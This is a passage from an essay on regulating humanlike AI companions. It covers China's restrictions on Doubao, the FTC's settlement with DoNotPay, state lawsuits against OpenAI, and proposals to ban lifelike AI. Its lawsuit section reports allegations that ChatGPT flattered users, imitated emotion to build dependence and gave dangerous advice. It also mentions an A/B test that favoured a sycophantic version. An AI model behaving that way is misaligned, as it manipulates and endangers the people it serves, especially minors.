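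ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang and gave them until October 15 to move their data. Maoxiang still offers companions to adults. Just Security reports that only four characters remain in its mode for minors: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese.

Some users were distressed by the loss, as others had been when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days over the loss. Li found ByteDance's other app an inadequate substitute. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest, or uploaded old conversations elsewhere to try to recreate their companions.

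Figures from the data firm QuestMobile allow a rough comparison of usage before and after the change. *红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (云飞, 2026) gives the September figures and the quarterly changes, and *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (金融界, 2026) identifies June as the baseline. The June values below are calculated from those changes.

| Average per user per month | June 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
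|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, number of uses | 76.7 | 72.0 | −6.1% |
| Doubao, minutes | 143.7 | 132.5 | −7.8% |
| DeepSeek, number of uses | 62.3 | 65.9 | +5.8% |
| DeepSeek, minutes | 124.8 | 136.7 | +9.5% |

Doubao's audience seems to have grown in the meantime. TechNode (2026) reported 382 million monthly users in May and a gain of nearly 14 million in June, or about 396 million in total, compared with 419 million in September. If the two counts are comparable, the number of users rose by about 6 percent while uses per person fell by about 6 percent, so total use hardly changed. However, the September count includes mini-programs that run inside other apps, and the earlier count may not.

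Losing devoted companion users could explain why the average user spent less time on Doubao. New users could also have lowered the average even if nobody cut back, because they often use an app less than established users do. Students may have used Doubao differently over the summer holidays, and DeepSeek may have improved. Neither article links the figures to the new rules.

Doubao kept a very large audience without user-built companions, which is good evidence that a general chatbot doesn't need them. But Doubao's own assistant still has a name and a conversational manner, so this isn't evidence that a general chatbot could do without any persona.

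The available revenue figures for companion apps stop too early to show the effect of the rules. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports that revenue from the AI-native products of MiniMax, which makes the companion apps Xingye and Talkie, doubled to $42.6 million. But MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) covers a period that ended two weeks before the rules took effect.

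Even a fall in the next results would be hard to interpret, because monthly users of Xingye and of ByteDance's BagelBell had already dropped by more than 12 percent in the year to June 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025).

There are some signs that companion users switched apps instead of giving up their companions. Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots gained users from Doubao and Qwen, and Just Security notes that smaller apps kept running. People who switch apps to keep a companion evidently want the companion itself, which fits the view that this market needs humanlike design. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Fu, doubts that the rules will substantially derail the industry, because companies are working on alternatives.

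No comparable before-and-after figures seem to exist for California or the European Union. Even if they did, they would be little evidence of whether a persona is needed, because companies there can comply without removing one.

### American enforcement against exaggerated claims

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that the company had not tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under an order completed in early 2025, the company cannot advertise the service as performing like a human lawyer without evidence.

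The FTC objected to DoNotPay's claim because it was unsupported, and the order didn't ban the service or its conversational manner. DoNotPay could lawfully make the same claim if it had proof. By that reasoning, a vendor that sells Nora as a replacement for a clerk should have evidence that customers can manage without the clerk, but a vendor that says only that Nora processes invoices would need evidence only of that.

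The agency's inquiry into companion chatbots has had less effect. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate these chatbots, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks. Such orders collect information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

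### The states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and assistance with suicide and violence.

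The suits also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependence. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbots of "pretending to be their fake friend", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Earlier cases use similar language. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, partly over a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists a September request for a temporary injunction in that case as still under consideration. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes humanlike design as a leading concern of attorneys general and Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as a possible model for other states.

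No court has yet ruled on the October allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other products lack. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted industry-wide policies. Such policies would also keep OpenAI from losing customers to rivals with warmer products, although OpenAI didn't make that argument in its statement.

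Besides proving the harms, the states would have to prove that imitating emotion itself kept people using ChatGPT or made them dependent on it. A chatbot with no persona could also give dangerous medical advice, and a reply can flatter someone without sounding human. If the cases get far enough that OpenAI has to hand over internal documents, these might include the results of A/B tests such as the one that favoured the sycophantic version HH. The size of that version's advantage would be some of the best evidence yet on the commercial value of a warm manner.

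### Proposals to ban lifelike AI

Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* argues that robots should look and sound like robots. It argues that letting AI appear human has no benefit, and predicts that companies will exploit the confusion by demanding "AI rights" that would entrench their own power. Suleyman also fears a movement for AI rights, but expects users who believe the illusion to lead it.

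In *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, Lim (2026), a professor of business law, shares the concern about deception but does not call for a ban. Lim points out that nobody called machinery a teammate during the industrial revolution. Lim also accepts that human qualities may make AI more approachable, a benefit that a ban would remove.

If firms add personas mainly to compete with each other, a ban also makes economic sense, but it has to bind all of them, or the sellers that ignore it will gain an advantage. In China, smaller apps kept offering companions after the large platforms stopped, and Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

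A ban on humanlike chatbots would take away something some users value. Fu interviewed Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who had moved to Chengdu for a first job without knowing anyone of the same age. Song wanted someone experienced and tolerant to talk to, and AI filled that role. Just Security cites research finding that even brief conversations with a chatbot can ease loneliness, and a study in which 91.7 percent of young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful. The second finding is a weak objection to a ban, because good advice doesn't require a humanlike manner. Song's case is a stronger objection, because a tool that answered like a reference book would hardly have felt like company.

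Vagueness is a more practical difficulty. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the definitions in China's rules and recommend combining a general definition with a list of examples. "Lifelike" would be even harder to define. It clearly covers a video avatar that passes for a person, but it might also cover a synthetic voice, the word "I" or an apology. A strict ban could remove useful hedges, because DeVrio and colleagues class some hedges as humanlike.

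Draft Chinese regulations on "digital humans", reported by GDN Online, would require a prominent label on all virtual human content and bar digital humans from offering intimate relationships to anyone under 18. Regulators can check for a label far more easily than they can decide whether a chatbot's manner is too lifelike, so narrower rules about specific features can be easier to enforce.

The ten-country study is weak evidence against a uniform worldwide rule. More humanlike versions of a chatbot increased users' trust in Brazil, while one such version reduced it in Japan, but these national results were only exploratory. Trust is also a poor measure of whether people need protection, because someone who trusts a chatbot more may be easier to mislead. Most of these laws are national anyway, so Brazil and Japan could adopt different ones.
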